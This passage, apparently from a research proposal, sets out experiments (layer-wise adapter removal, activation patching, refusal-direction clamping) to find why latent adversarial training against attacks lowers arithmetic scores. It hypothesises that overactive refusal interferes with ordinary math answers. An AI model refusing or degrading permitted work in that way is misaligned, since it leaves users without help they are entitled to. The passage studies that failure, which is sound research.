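A second test would undo the training in one layer at a time while leaving the rest in place. Many LAT models use low-rank adapters, which researchers can switch off in individual layers. In models without adapters, they can restore a layer's original weights. If overactive refusal is the cause, undoing the training in a few layers may be enough to restore written answers. If the damage is diffuse, recovery should be gradual, with each layer contributing a little.

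Switching off every adapter would restore the starting model and remove the robustness gained in training, so researchers also need to measure resistance to attacks at each step. The goal is to find layers whose changes harm arithmetic but contribute little to robustness. Because the adapters were trained together, disabling one may cause new errors. Also testing the model with only one layer's adapter switched on would help reveal such interactions.

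Activation patching could locate the fault more precisely. Suppose a LAT model answers "17 + 25 =" with 32. Researchers would run the starting model on the same prompt, save its residual stream after layer 10, and insert it at the same point in the LAT model, whose later layers would then run with their own weights. If the answer becomes 42, those layers can still use the original representation, and the fault lies in layer 10 or earlier. If the answer is still 32, at least part of the fault lies in the later layers.

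Repeating this at every layer would show where the correct answer returns. A sudden rise in the probability of 42 at one layer would suggest a localized fault, while a gradual rise would suggest damage across many layers. For longer solutions, researchers could give both models the same correct text and measure how strongly each prefers the correct next token over the best alternative, much as Li and colleagues did for translation.

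Patching can also fail because the two models encode the same information differently. Researchers should therefore also insert the starting model's activations into the LAT model on problems it already solves, and check that its answers stay correct. They should run the same test on a matched control, since ordinary fine-tuning can also create a mismatch between layers.

Researchers could test directly whether overactive refusal lowers the GSM8K score by holding the LAT model's activation along the refusal direction at its average for harmless prompts while the model solves the problems. If most of the lost points return, the model can still do the arithmetic and the refusal direction was interfering. If they do not, researchers could freeze the components that the starting model uses for arithmetic and repeat LAT to test whether changes to shared components caused the loss. A second run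 with the same number of randomly chosen components frozen would show whether any restriction on training has the same effect.
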